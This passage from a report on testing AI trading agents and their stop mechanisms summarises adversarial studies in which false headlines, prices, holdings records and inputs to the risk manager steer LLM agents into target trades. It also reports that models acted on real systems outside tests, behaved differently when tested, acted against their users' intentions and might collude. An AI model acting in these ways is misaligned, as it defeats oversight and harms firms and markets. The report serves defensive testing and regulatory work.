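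Hostile posts reduced the return of a single agent that read everything by 5 to 6 percentage points over the month. A team with separate analysts for social media, news and company accounts lost 0.6 points when 15% of the posts were hostile, 3.2 points at 30% and 4.4 at 75%. Two designs that forced the system to weigh opposing views lost at most 1.3 points. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did no harm. The designs ranked in the same order when tested with a different language model.

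This is good evidence that design matters, but it covers one stock in one month. As Sua and colleagues acknowledge, a relentlessly negative story can be right in a falling market, and a system designed to discount it might then hold its position too long.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked each role in a trading team in turn. They used Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have remembered the prices. Each attack aimed for a particular decision, and the researchers calculated

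success rate = days on which the attack produced the target decision ÷ days on which the system would otherwise have decided differently

| What the testers corrupted | Target: sell | Target: buy |
|---|---|---|
| News analyst's articles (10% of them) | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst's posts (10% of them) | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One of two debating researchers | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader's objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
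| Risk manager's input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Even when 80% of the articles were false, attacks meant to trigger a purchase succeeded only 30.6% of the time. Corrupting the risk manager was far more effective because this agent made the final decision and nothing downstream could correct it. The risk manager was a language model. The same tampering wouldn't have changed a position limit written in ordinary code, which doesn't interpret text, though the study didn't make that comparison.

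Voting protected against false sales much better than against false purchases. When three analysts voted, corrupting the news analyst produced a false sale on 0.7% of the eligible days but a false purchase on 44.2%. Testing only false sales would therefore have made the design look nearly immune. On 44.6% of the days eligible for a false purchase, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so the corrupted vote could complete a majority.

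### Attack prices and records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents $5,000 each and replayed one month of prices for about 100 US stocks, without trading fees. One agent chose its own tools and another followed fixed stages. The tool-choosing agent earned 7.81% with no added news and 11.59% with genuine news, but only 5.26% with fake news.

In another test, the researchers fed this agent false prices that showed Microsoft falling 61% to $200 and Apple falling 60% to $100. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the false prices rebounded and it sold everything. A day later, the false data was no longer dramatic, but the agent's reasoning still listed nine Apple shares that it had already sold, and it made no trades.

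False records of holdings caused the worst result. The fixed-stage agent kept selling a stock because its account always showed that it held shares. The simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), so the agent built up a huge short position in a rising market and lost 61%. The tool-choosing agent's account always showed no shares, so it kept buying, and its largest holding rose from 39% to 63% of the portfolio. Its return improved from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock happened to go up.

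A red team that scored attacks by profit would have counted that last attack as harmless. For an override test, it is more useful to know whether a position limit outside the agent stopped the buying. The limit should use the broker's or exchange's record of holdings, because a limit that relies on the same corrupted data as the agent will fail too.

### Break parts of the stopping route

The routine drill tests the stop command when most of the equipment is working. The red team removes parts of the route that carries the command, using the isolated copy of the system.

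| Fault | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Cut one exchange link after the stop command but before the cancellations are confirmed | The firm treats those orders as live and cancels them another way |
| Stale prices | Freeze the feed while the simulated market falls | An alarm detects the age of the prices and stops trading |
| Absent operator | Tell the person on duty not to respond | A deputy with full authority takes over within a set time |
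| Failed supplier | Block all responses from the language model | The gateway closes and cancels orders without the model |

Stale prices can disable an automatic stop without any sign of a fault. Suppose a system holds 50,000 shares, its feed freezes at $40, and the market falls to $37. The firm has lost $150,000, but its software calculates a loss of zero, so a $100,000 loss limit never triggers. The fix is a separate rule that halts trading when prices are more than a few seconds old.

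A supplier failure can cause trouble even if the firm has arranged a replacement. Some systems switch to another company's model when the usual one doesn't respond. The replacement may respond to the same prompt by selling when the original would have waited, and the firm may never have tested it. Testers should let the switch happen during a simulated fall and record the replacement's first orders.

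The team can then combine faults in pairs, as with the crash scenarios. It's also worth checking whether false information can set off the stop when nothing is wrong. A competitor might gain if a large buyer suddenly left a thin market, so a stop that one bad price can set off is a weakness.

### Record, repair and retest

For each attack, the testers record which information was false, what the system decided, which orders it sent, which control responded and how quickly. A changed decision doesn't always cause a loss. Na and colleagues changed about 97% of eligible decisions by corrupting the risk manager, yet the median successful attack didn't change the value of a $100,000 portfolio. One likely reason is that the system couldn't sell short, so a false order to sell did nothing when the portfolio held no shares. The same decision could be very expensive for a firm with a large holding.

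The testers also need repeated runs without an attack. When Na and colleagues reran their experiments with the models' randomness set to zero, success rates still differed between repetitions by 4.2 percentage points on average. A drop from 22% to 19% after a repair may therefore be normal variation between runs.

After a repair, the team should repeat the original attack and try new versions of it, because a firm can easily block one false headline without fixing the underlying weakness. It should also test true headlines to check how many the repair blocks. Suppose 1,000 headlines include five false ones, and a new filter blocks 80% of false headlines and 5% of true ones. It blocks four false headlines and about 50 true ones, so more than nine in ten of the blocked headlines are true. That may be acceptable if blocked headlines are only held briefly until a second source confirms them,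 but not if the trading system never receives news of a real bankruptcy.

Results can also depend on how testers present the false item. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, one model ignored every false item labelled as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared unlabelled among real news. A retest using only labelled items would have made the model look completely fixed when it was still vulnerable to unlabelled ones.

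### The cyber tests that banks already undergo

Regulators already have a model for adversarial testing in threat-led penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a financial firm using the methods of its likely attackers. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014. The ECB and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required firms that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. TIBER-EU is now a guide to carrying out the DORA tests.

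| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the intelligence | An accredited outside company | An outside company |
| Who attacks | Accredited outside testers | Usually outside testers; DORA lets some firms use their own staff for part of the cycle |
| Who knows | A small control group at the firm, the hired companies and the regulators | A small control team, the hired companies and the test authority |
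| Who sees the result | The firm and its supervisors | The firm and the authority, which receives the main findings and the repair plan |

The firm's defenders aren't told in advance, so the test also shows whether they notice the attack. Under DORA, attackers and defenders review the attack together afterwards. Individual results stay confidential, but the UK authorities publish common themes from CBEST. Recent summaries mostly describe basic weaknesses, including badly configured or unpatched systems, weak passwords, overly broad access rights, gaps in detection, and staff the testers could deceive.

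These findings matter for AI trading systems, even though CBEST isn't designed around such systems. An intruder with a stolen password and overly broad access might be able to edit an agent's instructions or its record of holdings. Such edits were among the most damaging attacks in the academic studies.

To cover trading decisions, the tests would need to define success differently. Cyber testers usually stop once they have shown that they could reach an important system. But someone who posts a false headline doesn't need to break in, and the harm begins when the trading system acts on it. The intelligence company would therefore have to study who might profit from misleading the system, and the attacking team would need people who understand markets. The staff who don't know about the test should include traders and risk managers as well as the security team.

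DORA tests run on live systems, where it is sensible to test whether an intruder can get in but far too dangerous to feed a trading agent false prices. The work could be split between two teams. The cyber team would check on the live system whether an intruder could change the record of holdings, but would not change it. A second team would make the change in an isolated copy and watch how the agent trades. The second test should happen much more often than every three years, since a supplier may replace the model several times in that period.

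### Keep the test away from the real market

In 2026, several AI laboratories reported that models under evaluation had acted on real systems outside the test. A trading system that did the same could place real orders in response to news that the testers invented.

The test copy of the agent should contain no passwords or keys for live accounts, and the network should block every outside address except those the test needs, because telling an agent that it's in a simulation doesn't isolate it. If the agent uses a supplier's model over the internet, that connection should carry only requests to the model. Before the agent starts, an ordinary program can try to reach the real broker from inside the test environment. If it gets any reply, the test shouldn't begin.

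Code that the agent writes needs the same treatment. Wang and Saxena found that two of the seven published trading systems they examined ran model-written code directly on the host computer, with no sandbox (a sealed area for running untrusted programs). Such code might reach anything the computer can, including a broker's website that isn't among the agent's official tools.

Some faults appear only on a live brokerage or exchange connection. Tests for these faults should use genuine information, a separate account and broker-set limits that the agent's login can't change. A $2,000 deposit caps the loss at $2,000 only if the account can't borrow, sell short or trade contracts that can lose more than they cost. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, the agent with the false record of holdings started with $5,000, and its positions averaged about six and a half times its capital. During a live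 test, someone at the broker should be ready to block new orders from the account and cancel open ones, using a system the agent can't access.

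## What a passed test shows and what it does not

A passed test is evidence about one version of a trading system, under the conditions its testers chose. The number of trials also limits how strong that evidence is, and this limit is the easiest to calculate.

### How many passes are enough

A firm can stop its system successfully 59 times in a row and still have a stop that fails almost one time in 20. If p is the true probability that a stop fails, and the trials are independent (the result of one doesn't help to predict another), then

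probability of n passes in a row = (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate p of 5% and n = 59 trials, the probability of passing every trial is 4.8%. By convention, an outcome with a probability below 5% is unlikely enough to reject the assumption behind it. So 59 passes with no failures are just enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is even lower takes many more trials.

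| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A firm should choose the number of trials in advance and report every series it starts. Even if the true failure rate is 5%, about one in every 21 series of 59 trials will contain no failures, so a firm that keeps starting new series without fixing the system will eventually get a clean one.

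One live drill a week would take over a year to reach 59 trials and nearly six years to reach 299. An automated drill run every five minutes in an isolated copy of the system would reach 299 in about 25 hours. It makes sense to estimate the failure rate in the copy and use the few live drills to check that the copy behaves like the real system.

Testing the whole stop also takes fewer trials than testing its parts. For a stop with 12 independent connections to be 99% reliable, each connection must be 99.92% reliable, and showing that would take about 3,600 clean trials per connection. Testing all 12 together takes 299 clean trials to show 99% reliability, and the connections don't have to be independent.

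### Why repeats of one scenario add little

If a stop works whenever the price feed is healthy and fails whenever the feed freezes, 299 runs with a healthy feed will all pass. They show that the failure rate with a healthy feed is probably below 1%, but the failure rate with a frozen feed is 100%. If ordinary software gets identical inputs each time, 299 runs provide no more evidence than one.

Most tests fall between that extreme and full independence. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent trials a set of repeated runs is worth:

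effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If a system passes ten scenarios run 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. With 60 scenarios run five times each and the same ρ, 300 passed runs are equivalent to 100 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

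Testers have to assume a value for ρ because they cannot estimate it from a series without failures. Their scenarios are also not a random sample of future crashes, so the 3% applies only to crashes like the ones they simulated, and nobody can calculate how many real crashes will be like those.

### What a simulated market leaves out

A firm doesn't know how many other AI trading systems hold the same stock or how much of it they hold, and either can decide the result of a simulated crash. If buyers will take 300,000 shares near the current price and each AI system holds 50,000, the market can absorb sales by six systems but not by seven. A test with five would pass. Public figures are little help, since a count of accounts, such as Robinhood's 150,000, doesn't show which stocks the agents own. Designers have to pick a number, as Wang and Saxena did when they put 400 agents in their simulated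 market. A test is more informative if designers keep adding AI traders until it fails and report how many it took.

The Bank of England and the FCA discuss such problems with banks, technology companies and academics in the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members observed that effective tests of contagion, the spread of trouble between firms, could require a cross-firm approach. They also distinguished contagion that unfolds within minutes of a supplier's outage from correlated errors that spread gradually and may become visible only when someone compares firms. An hour-long simulated crash could catch contagion from an outage but would almost certainly miss the gradual errors.

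The system may change after the test. Members said in February that outside vendors often update their models at short notice and that firms may have little control over this, according to the Bank of England's minutes. According to the June minutes, the parts of an AI system can also change independently, so testers need to examine each part as well as the whole. For example, a firm could keep the same trading model but get a new version of the model that summarises its news, so the trading model would make decisions from different text.

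Some earlier evidence still holds after a model update. If the stop works at the order gateway, 299 successful trials with the old model are still good evidence that the gateway closes, because the model plays no part in closing it. Results about when the agent sells, or how it reacts to a fake headline, apply only to the old version. If the firm keeps the two sets of results separate, it doesn't have to repeat every test after each update.

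### When a model behaves differently in a test

In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). A trading simulation gives a model many signs that it isn't in a real market, such as a round $100,000 account, a missing broker or a date that doesn't match the news.

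This is a serious problem for a stop that depends on the model's cooperation. If the stop is a message telling the agent to cancel its orders, a pass shows only that the agent obeyed in a setting that may have looked like a test. More runs in the same setting wouldn't help, because they could look like tests too.

When the stop is outside the model, the test result depends less on how the model behaves. A closed gateway blocks every order, whatever the model has decided. Testers can even replace the model with a simple script that ignores all instructions and tries every known route to the market. If the gateway stops the script, the result doesn't depend on how a language model behaves under test.

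The June minutes describe a similar idea, "execution boundaries", which are controls that separate a model's reasoning from the fixed actions of the surrounding software. Members thought the technical means to build these controls were increasingly well established. Human approval is a weaker alternative for fast systems. Breeden told the same June audience that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026).

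An outside stop still leaves two gaps. The agent may have a route to the market that nobody listed, and it may behave differently before the stop than it did in the test. If it sent five orders before the automatic limit acted in the simulation but sends 50 in a real crash, the gateway may close just as fast, but the firm will hold a much larger position than it expected. Comparing the rate and size of orders in the test with those in live trading is a simple way to look for such differences, although data from calm days can't show how the agent would act in a crash.

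### The harm a working stop can do

A stop can meet all its pass criteria and still cost the firm money. For example, a firm might buy $10 million of shares and protect itself by selling index futures of the same value. If the stop arrives when the firm has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of the futures, $6 million of shares are left unprotected, and a 3% fall would cost the firm $180,000. Kill functionality cancels all orders, so it can also cancel those meant to limit a loss.

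The firm could let a separate program complete the hedge after the stop, which would reduce the exposure if the program had accurate records. But if the firm stopped trading because its records were wrong, the program might sell futures against shares the firm doesn't own. A reasonable compromise is to allow such trades only after the firm has matched its positions against the exchange's or broker's records. In any case, drills should include a stop halfway through a hedged trade, since a stop between trades will make the remaining exposure look smaller than it can be.

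A stop may also interrupt services that have nothing to do with the fault. At the Consortium's February meeting, some members questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions, for example by impeding payments across the financial system. The Bank of England's minutes don't identify a real case, and they record members' views rather than the Bank's policy. If a trading system shares a server with the software that delivers collateral to a clearing house, switching off the server could make the firm miss a payment. Cancelling orders at the gateway is safer than cutting the power, and a drill should check what else stops working.

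Members also noted in February that AI may make decisions too quickly for the usual chain of people who approve a kill switch. That speed is a reason for automatic triggers, but they would make the payments problem worse because nobody would have time to check what depends on the system.

The third kind of harm is to the market. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 10,000 shares of a stock within 2% of its price. If one stops, someone selling 50,000 shares can still find buyers for all of them. If eight stop because the same 1% fall sets off all their triggers, the other two will buy only 20,000 shares, and the seller has to find buyers for the remaining 30,000 at much lower prices. The effect of many traders leaving or pausing at once is hard to reproduce, so real halts are the best evidence.

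### 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, US exchanges paused trading in hundreds of securities under Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC counted 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like company stock but represent a basket of investments.

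An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, later explained that this mechanism can break down if the market in the basket becomes disorderly or dealers step away (Markets Media, *SEC Eyes LULD*). On 24 August, dealers also lacked many of the usual prices. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes into the trading day, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, although other venues were trading them.

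That figure comes from the SEC staff's main account, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary the website Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted. Staff found that the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below for exchange-traded products, while selling surged.

*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff paper by Gerig and Murphy (2016), examines how the 302 ETFs that paused that day differed from the rest of the 1,569 then trading. In a sample of 926, the quarter of ETFs with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter with the largest surges in volume were seven times as likely. But an ETF's liquidity on the four previous Mondays didn't predict whether it would pause. A simulated market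 whose depth is based on ordinary days may therefore not show which ETFs would pause in a crash.

Even near-identical funds traded very differently on the morning of August 24, 2015. A consultancy's analysis in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three ETFs that track the S&P 500. Two followed the price of S&P 500 futures fairly closely. Trading in the third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its best buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size. Testing a system with one of the first two funds would have shown little about the third.

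The pauses may also have made it harder for people to protect their holdings with options. In the same analysis, options on ETFs that had paused went longer without firm prices than options on other ETFs, even excluding the pauses themselves. The study was exploratory and doesn't show that the pauses caused this, since the ETFs that paused were also the ones in most trouble. Still, a firm that plans to hedge with options after stopping its system should test what happens when nobody will quote a price for those options.

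Some market participants thought Limit Up-Limit Down had also slowed the recovery. The price bands were twice as wide before 9:45 a.m. as later in the morning, so ETF prices could fall in bigger steps than they could afterwards rise. ICI, the fund industry body, argued that exchanges' differing procedures for reopening a security may have added to the volatility. In January 2017, an SEC order in the Federal Register approved a new reopening process. Under the process described in an October 2017 Federal Register notice, a pause continues until the listing exchange has reopened the stock, and other venues must wait for new price bands. A simulator that ends every pause after exactly five minutes will therefore make some halts too short.

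Pauses can still be useful. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, another SEC staff paper, Moise and Flaherty (2017) found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause. This suggests that a brief shortage of orders, rather than real news, triggers many pauses. It doesn't prove that the pause brought the price back, because the shortage might have ended anyway.

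The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trip on 24 August, although the largest S&P 500 ETF fell 7.8% and the threshold was 7%. The breaker follows the index, which fell only 5.2%. Until a stock opened on its main exchange, the official calculation used Friday's closing price, so the index was out of date during the worst minutes. The industry's tests of halt messages wouldn't have revealed this, because they only check whether firms are ready for a message once it is sent.

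### March 2020

Less than five years later, the market-wide breaker tripped four times in eight trading days. The table's figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study the exchanges and FINRA conducted at the SEC's request.

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
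| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On average, the reopening auctions and any opening auctions earlier that day were together about as large as normal opening auctions in January. Second-to-second price movements in most stocks soon settled to about their level on other days that turbulent spring.

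Linked markets halted later than the stock market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in S&P 500 futures by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. An AI system that trades both shares and futures could have kept selling futures during that minute, so tests should simulate the delay as well as the halt.

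The claim that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the claim that they worked mechanically. The exchanges were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms, and had no equivalent market without a halt. Extreme volatility also tends to subside by itself. The SEC found the same evidence inconclusive on whether the halts calmed the market. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thought it would probably have been fine without them.

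*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to isolate the effect of trading halts by measuring how affected trading changed relative to a control group. The halts made prices more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after reopening, but they also increased trading and brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. A system that restarts the moment a halt ends would therefore trade in the worst conditions, while one that waits a few minutes might find more buyers.

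The small number of halts is another reason for caution. Even if all four were harmless and independent, the calculation for clean trials would allow a harm rate of up to 53%. They weren't independent, since they all happened within a fortnight during one crisis.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A simulation can also go wrong if its traders ignore an approaching halt. Real traders who see a halt coming and fear being unable to sell may rush to sell first, and so bring on the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

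Vereckey describes a theoretical model by Chen and three colleagues that compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt leaves investors stuck with their holdings while news keeps arriving, so they are less willing to own shares as the threshold approaches. Prices have to fall further to attract buyers, which makes the halt more likely. The researchers also studied S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all increased as the market neared the threshold. This fits the model, but large falls are usually volatile even without a circuit breaker, so the pattern alone isn't proof.

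The largest set of real halts is evidence against the idea that traders rush to trade before a halt. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers in Times of High-Frequency Trading?* examined 3,271 automatic interruptions on two large European exchanges. Trading slowed as the price neared the threshold, and in falling markets the price began to recover. The result was the same whether or not the exchange disclosed the threshold. If traders had been rushing to trade before the halt, the rush should have been easier to see where the threshold was public.

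Evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether circuit breakers have a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near a threshold. An early reading by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that they appeared to, but cautioned that it was hard to say what would have happened otherwise. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a later study using detailed trading data, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed instead of settling around a threshold. It drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which has never been reached.

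The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the evidence against a rush comes from short interruptions, and being stuck for 15 minutes is less frightening than being stuck overnight. In October 1997, US stocks fell another 200 points soon after a first halt, triggering a second that closed the market for the day. The Working Group reports a consensus that having the two thresholds so close together, and the threat of closure, may have added to the selling. In January 2016, China began halting trading after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities abandoned the system. US traders would also face closure for the day if the market fell towards 20%, so the calm before the 15-minute halts of 2020 is weak evidence about how they would react to a fall that large.

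None of these studies isolates AI traders. An LLM trading agent may know the circuit-breaker rules from its training data, and testers can also state them in its instructions. Testers could run the same crash twice, once with agents that receive the rules and the current distance to the threshold, and once with agents that receive neither. If the informed agents sell earlier, a test that leaves out this information will make the halt look more helpful than it is. The test should include a halt that lasts until the next day, because a rush to sell before the halt seems most likely in that case.

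### When to test again

RTS 6 requires European firms to assess their systems every year, but AI models can change a lot in that time. In the text of her June speech, Breeden said that the length of software task that the latest models could complete had been doubling roughly every four months by 2024, and that the pace might since have increased. At a four-month rate, that length would double three times between annual tests. This suggests that a firm should retest after specific events as well as once a year, although the figure is for software tasks and doesn't show how quickly a trading agent's behaviour will change.

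| Claim | Test that supports it | What stays unproven | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop cancels every order in time | Repeated drills in an isolated copy, with a few live drills | Failure rates below the calculated limit; faults that no drill included | After a change to the gateway, a connection or a limit |
| The stop works without the model's cooperation | Drills with the model frozen, and with a script that ignores commands | Whether the agent has a route to the market that nobody listed | After the agent gains a tool, login or broker |
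| The firm can bear what it still holds after a stop | Drills that interrupt hedged trades, followed by a simulated fall | Losses if prices fall further than in the test or hedges are unavailable | After the firm trades a new product or raises its position limits |
| The system trades acceptably in a crash | Many simulated scenarios, with different numbers of AI traders | How many real AI systems hold the same stocks; whether the model behaves the same outside a test | After a change to any model, the instructions or the data |
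| The system withstands false information | Adversarial tests with false headlines, prices and records | Attacks that nobody has tried | After a repair, a new data source or a newly discovered attack |
| Stopping doesn't make the crash worse | The same simulated crash with and without the stop, as more firms stop together | How many firms would really stop at once; whether traders would rush to sell before a long halt | After a real halt, a change in circuit-breaker rules or rapid growth in AI trading |

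## Who should run the tests

A trading firm can't find out how many of its competitors would stop trading at the same moment, so someone else has to run at least part of the testing. The candidates, none of which could do all the testing alone, are the firm, its broker, an exchange, a hired independent tester, a financial regulator, a central bank and a public institute that tests AI models.

### What each tester can reach

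The entries in this table are rough judgements, and legal powers differ between countries.

| Tester | Access to the system | Sight of the whole market | Independence | Technical skill | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Full, except inside a rented model | Its own orders and public data | None | Knows its own code best | Full, over itself |
| Broker | Customers' orders and accounts, not their models | Its own customers | Partial; it earns money from their trading | Good on order controls | Can refuse orders or close an account |
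| Exchange | Members' orders and test connections | Its own market | Partial; members pay its fees | Good on order handling, weaker on language models | Can disconnect a member |
| Independent tester | Whatever the contract allows | Very little | Good, though the firm usually pays | Varies; can hire specialists | None |
| Financial regulator | Can demand records and explanations | Good, but often after the event | High | Limited on AI | Strong over firms it authorises |
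| Central bank | Mostly through the firms it supervises | The widest view across markets | High | Strong on markets, weaker on AI | Strong over banks, weak over others |
| Public AI safety institute | Models, usually by agreement with suppliers | None | High | Strong on AI, weaker on trading | None |

Only the firm can run a complete drill of its stop, because no one else can freeze the model, surprise the operators and rebuild the gateway afterwards. The firm can also attack its own system and run it in a simulated crash, but it has to guess how other traders would behave.

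A broker can practise blocking one account, or ten thousand, and check whether any orders still get through. If a customer runs an agent on a laptop, the broker is probably the only party that will test anything, but it can't see what the customer holds elsewhere.

An exchange can rehearse cancelling a member's orders. It could also host a simulated crash in which several members' systems trade with one another, since members already connect to its test sessions. The simulation would cover only that exchange's products, though. For example, a test on a stock exchange alone would have missed the extra minute of futures trading after each halt in March 2020.

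Independent testers are best suited to adversarial tests, where it helps not to share the designers' assumptions. An independent team that visited 20 firms might notice that 15 of them used the same model with nearly the same instructions, but its confidentiality agreements would probably stop it from telling anyone.

Few financial regulators employ people who could examine an LLM trading agent in detail, but they can make a firm pay for someone who can. In the UK, the FCA and the PRA can require a firm to commission a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. They could use that power to order a live drill, and they would learn more about a kill switch from the drill than from the firm's self-assessment.

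A central bank can give dozens of firms the same scenario at once and add up the results. If it also supervises banks, it can raise the capital requirements of those with weak controls. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told MPs on the Treasury Committee on 14 July that supervisors do this when banks can't manage risk properly (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The Bank can't use this penalty against hedge funds it doesn't supervise.

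The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could examine whether a model acts differently when it appears to be in a test. In its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the whole financial system, judged testing by such specialists important for safe deployment. But a model is only part of a trading system. The same model could be fairly harmless with a 200-share limit and dangerous with a login at a second broker, and the institute wouldn't know about the limit or the login unless the firm told it.

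### The dispute in Britain

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though he listed herding among the potential risks. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank would keep monitoring and, if concerned, would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

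In January 2026, the Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA conduct "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI, and it criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach. It also called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would give financial authorities direct oversight of the services they provide to the industry.

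In her letter of 1 April, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" charge on the Bank's behalf. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets. The results would inform its broader stress tests. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and working on the joint simulations of herding. Its staff were meeting firms it did not supervise to learn how they used AI, and were working with the AI Security Institute on risks from advanced agents.

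That is a lot of work, and calling it "wait and see" was a little unfair. Still, nothing in the letter would require a firm to show that it can stop its AI trading system. The Committee had asked for a test of firms' readiness, and the Bank mostly offered research into what might go wrong. In July, Bailey also described to the Committee a stress exercise the Bank had run on a collapse in AI share prices. That exercise covers investors losing faith in AI companies, so it can't show how AI traders would behave in a crash.

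In April, Breeden called the existing approach to regulation flexible and effective. Her tone had changed by 30 June, when she said in a speech at the ECB forum that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be needed. She also raised market-wide kill switches, which Computer Weekly put in its headline, but only as one of several questions for the simulation work, and she gave no design or date for them.

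Breeden said in the speech that asking whether firms can use models well was no longer enough, because someone also has to observe and contain what the models do together. This is a better argument for outside testing than the kill switches, because a firm can take responsibility for its own use of a model but has no way to observe the combined result.

Two weeks later, Bailey told the Committee that agentic trading was still "more talk than actuality". He thought banks would first have to settle who is liable when an agent misbehaves. As he understood the traditional law of agency, a human agent who exceeds instructions can be liable for the consequences, but software can't, so the bank would probably have to answer for everything its software did. Bailey stressed that he wasn't a lawyer and that the point had hardly been tested. An MP asked him to send a fuller answer in writing.

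The Bank and the FCA published new figures on adoption in October. Business Quarter reports that 80% of those who completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover agents of every kind across financial services, so the share of firms that let agents trade is probably much smaller.

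Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed as "Principals and Agents". One of the dangers Jakubowski reported from the speech, collusion between AI trading agents, is particularly hard for a firm to test for on its own, because it takes at least two agents and they may well belong to different firms.

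When the FPC met on 19 November, it still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, according to Business Quarter. In its published record, the FPC said recent incidents had shown that the risk of agents acting against their users' intentions grows as they take on more complex tasks. It called for robust access controls and monitoring. The Bank of England reported that it was adapting its tests to assess the financial system's resilience to threats that advanced AI makes possible, but most of the measures listed around that statement concern cyber attacks. Ten months after the Committee's recommendation, the Bank appears to have announced no stress test of AI trading systems.

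### How the Bank questions many firms at once

The Bank has a format it could adapt, the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES). It launched the first one in June 2023 and published the final results in November 2024. About 50 organisations took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The Bank described an imaginary market shock lasting ten working days and asked each organisation what it would do.

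In the first round, each firm worked out how much cash it would need, what it would sell and whom it would ask for a loan. The Bank added up the answers and looked for conflicts between them. It then gave each firm an updated picture that reflected the others' answers, and asked again.

This showed that some funds expected to borrow more from banks during the crisis than the banks were willing to lend, which no single-firm test could have found. Suppose a fund plans to borrow £100 million from its bank, and the bank plans to reduce its lending by the same amount. Each passes its own stress test because the fund assumes it will get the loan and the bank assumes it can refuse, but those assumptions can't both be true.

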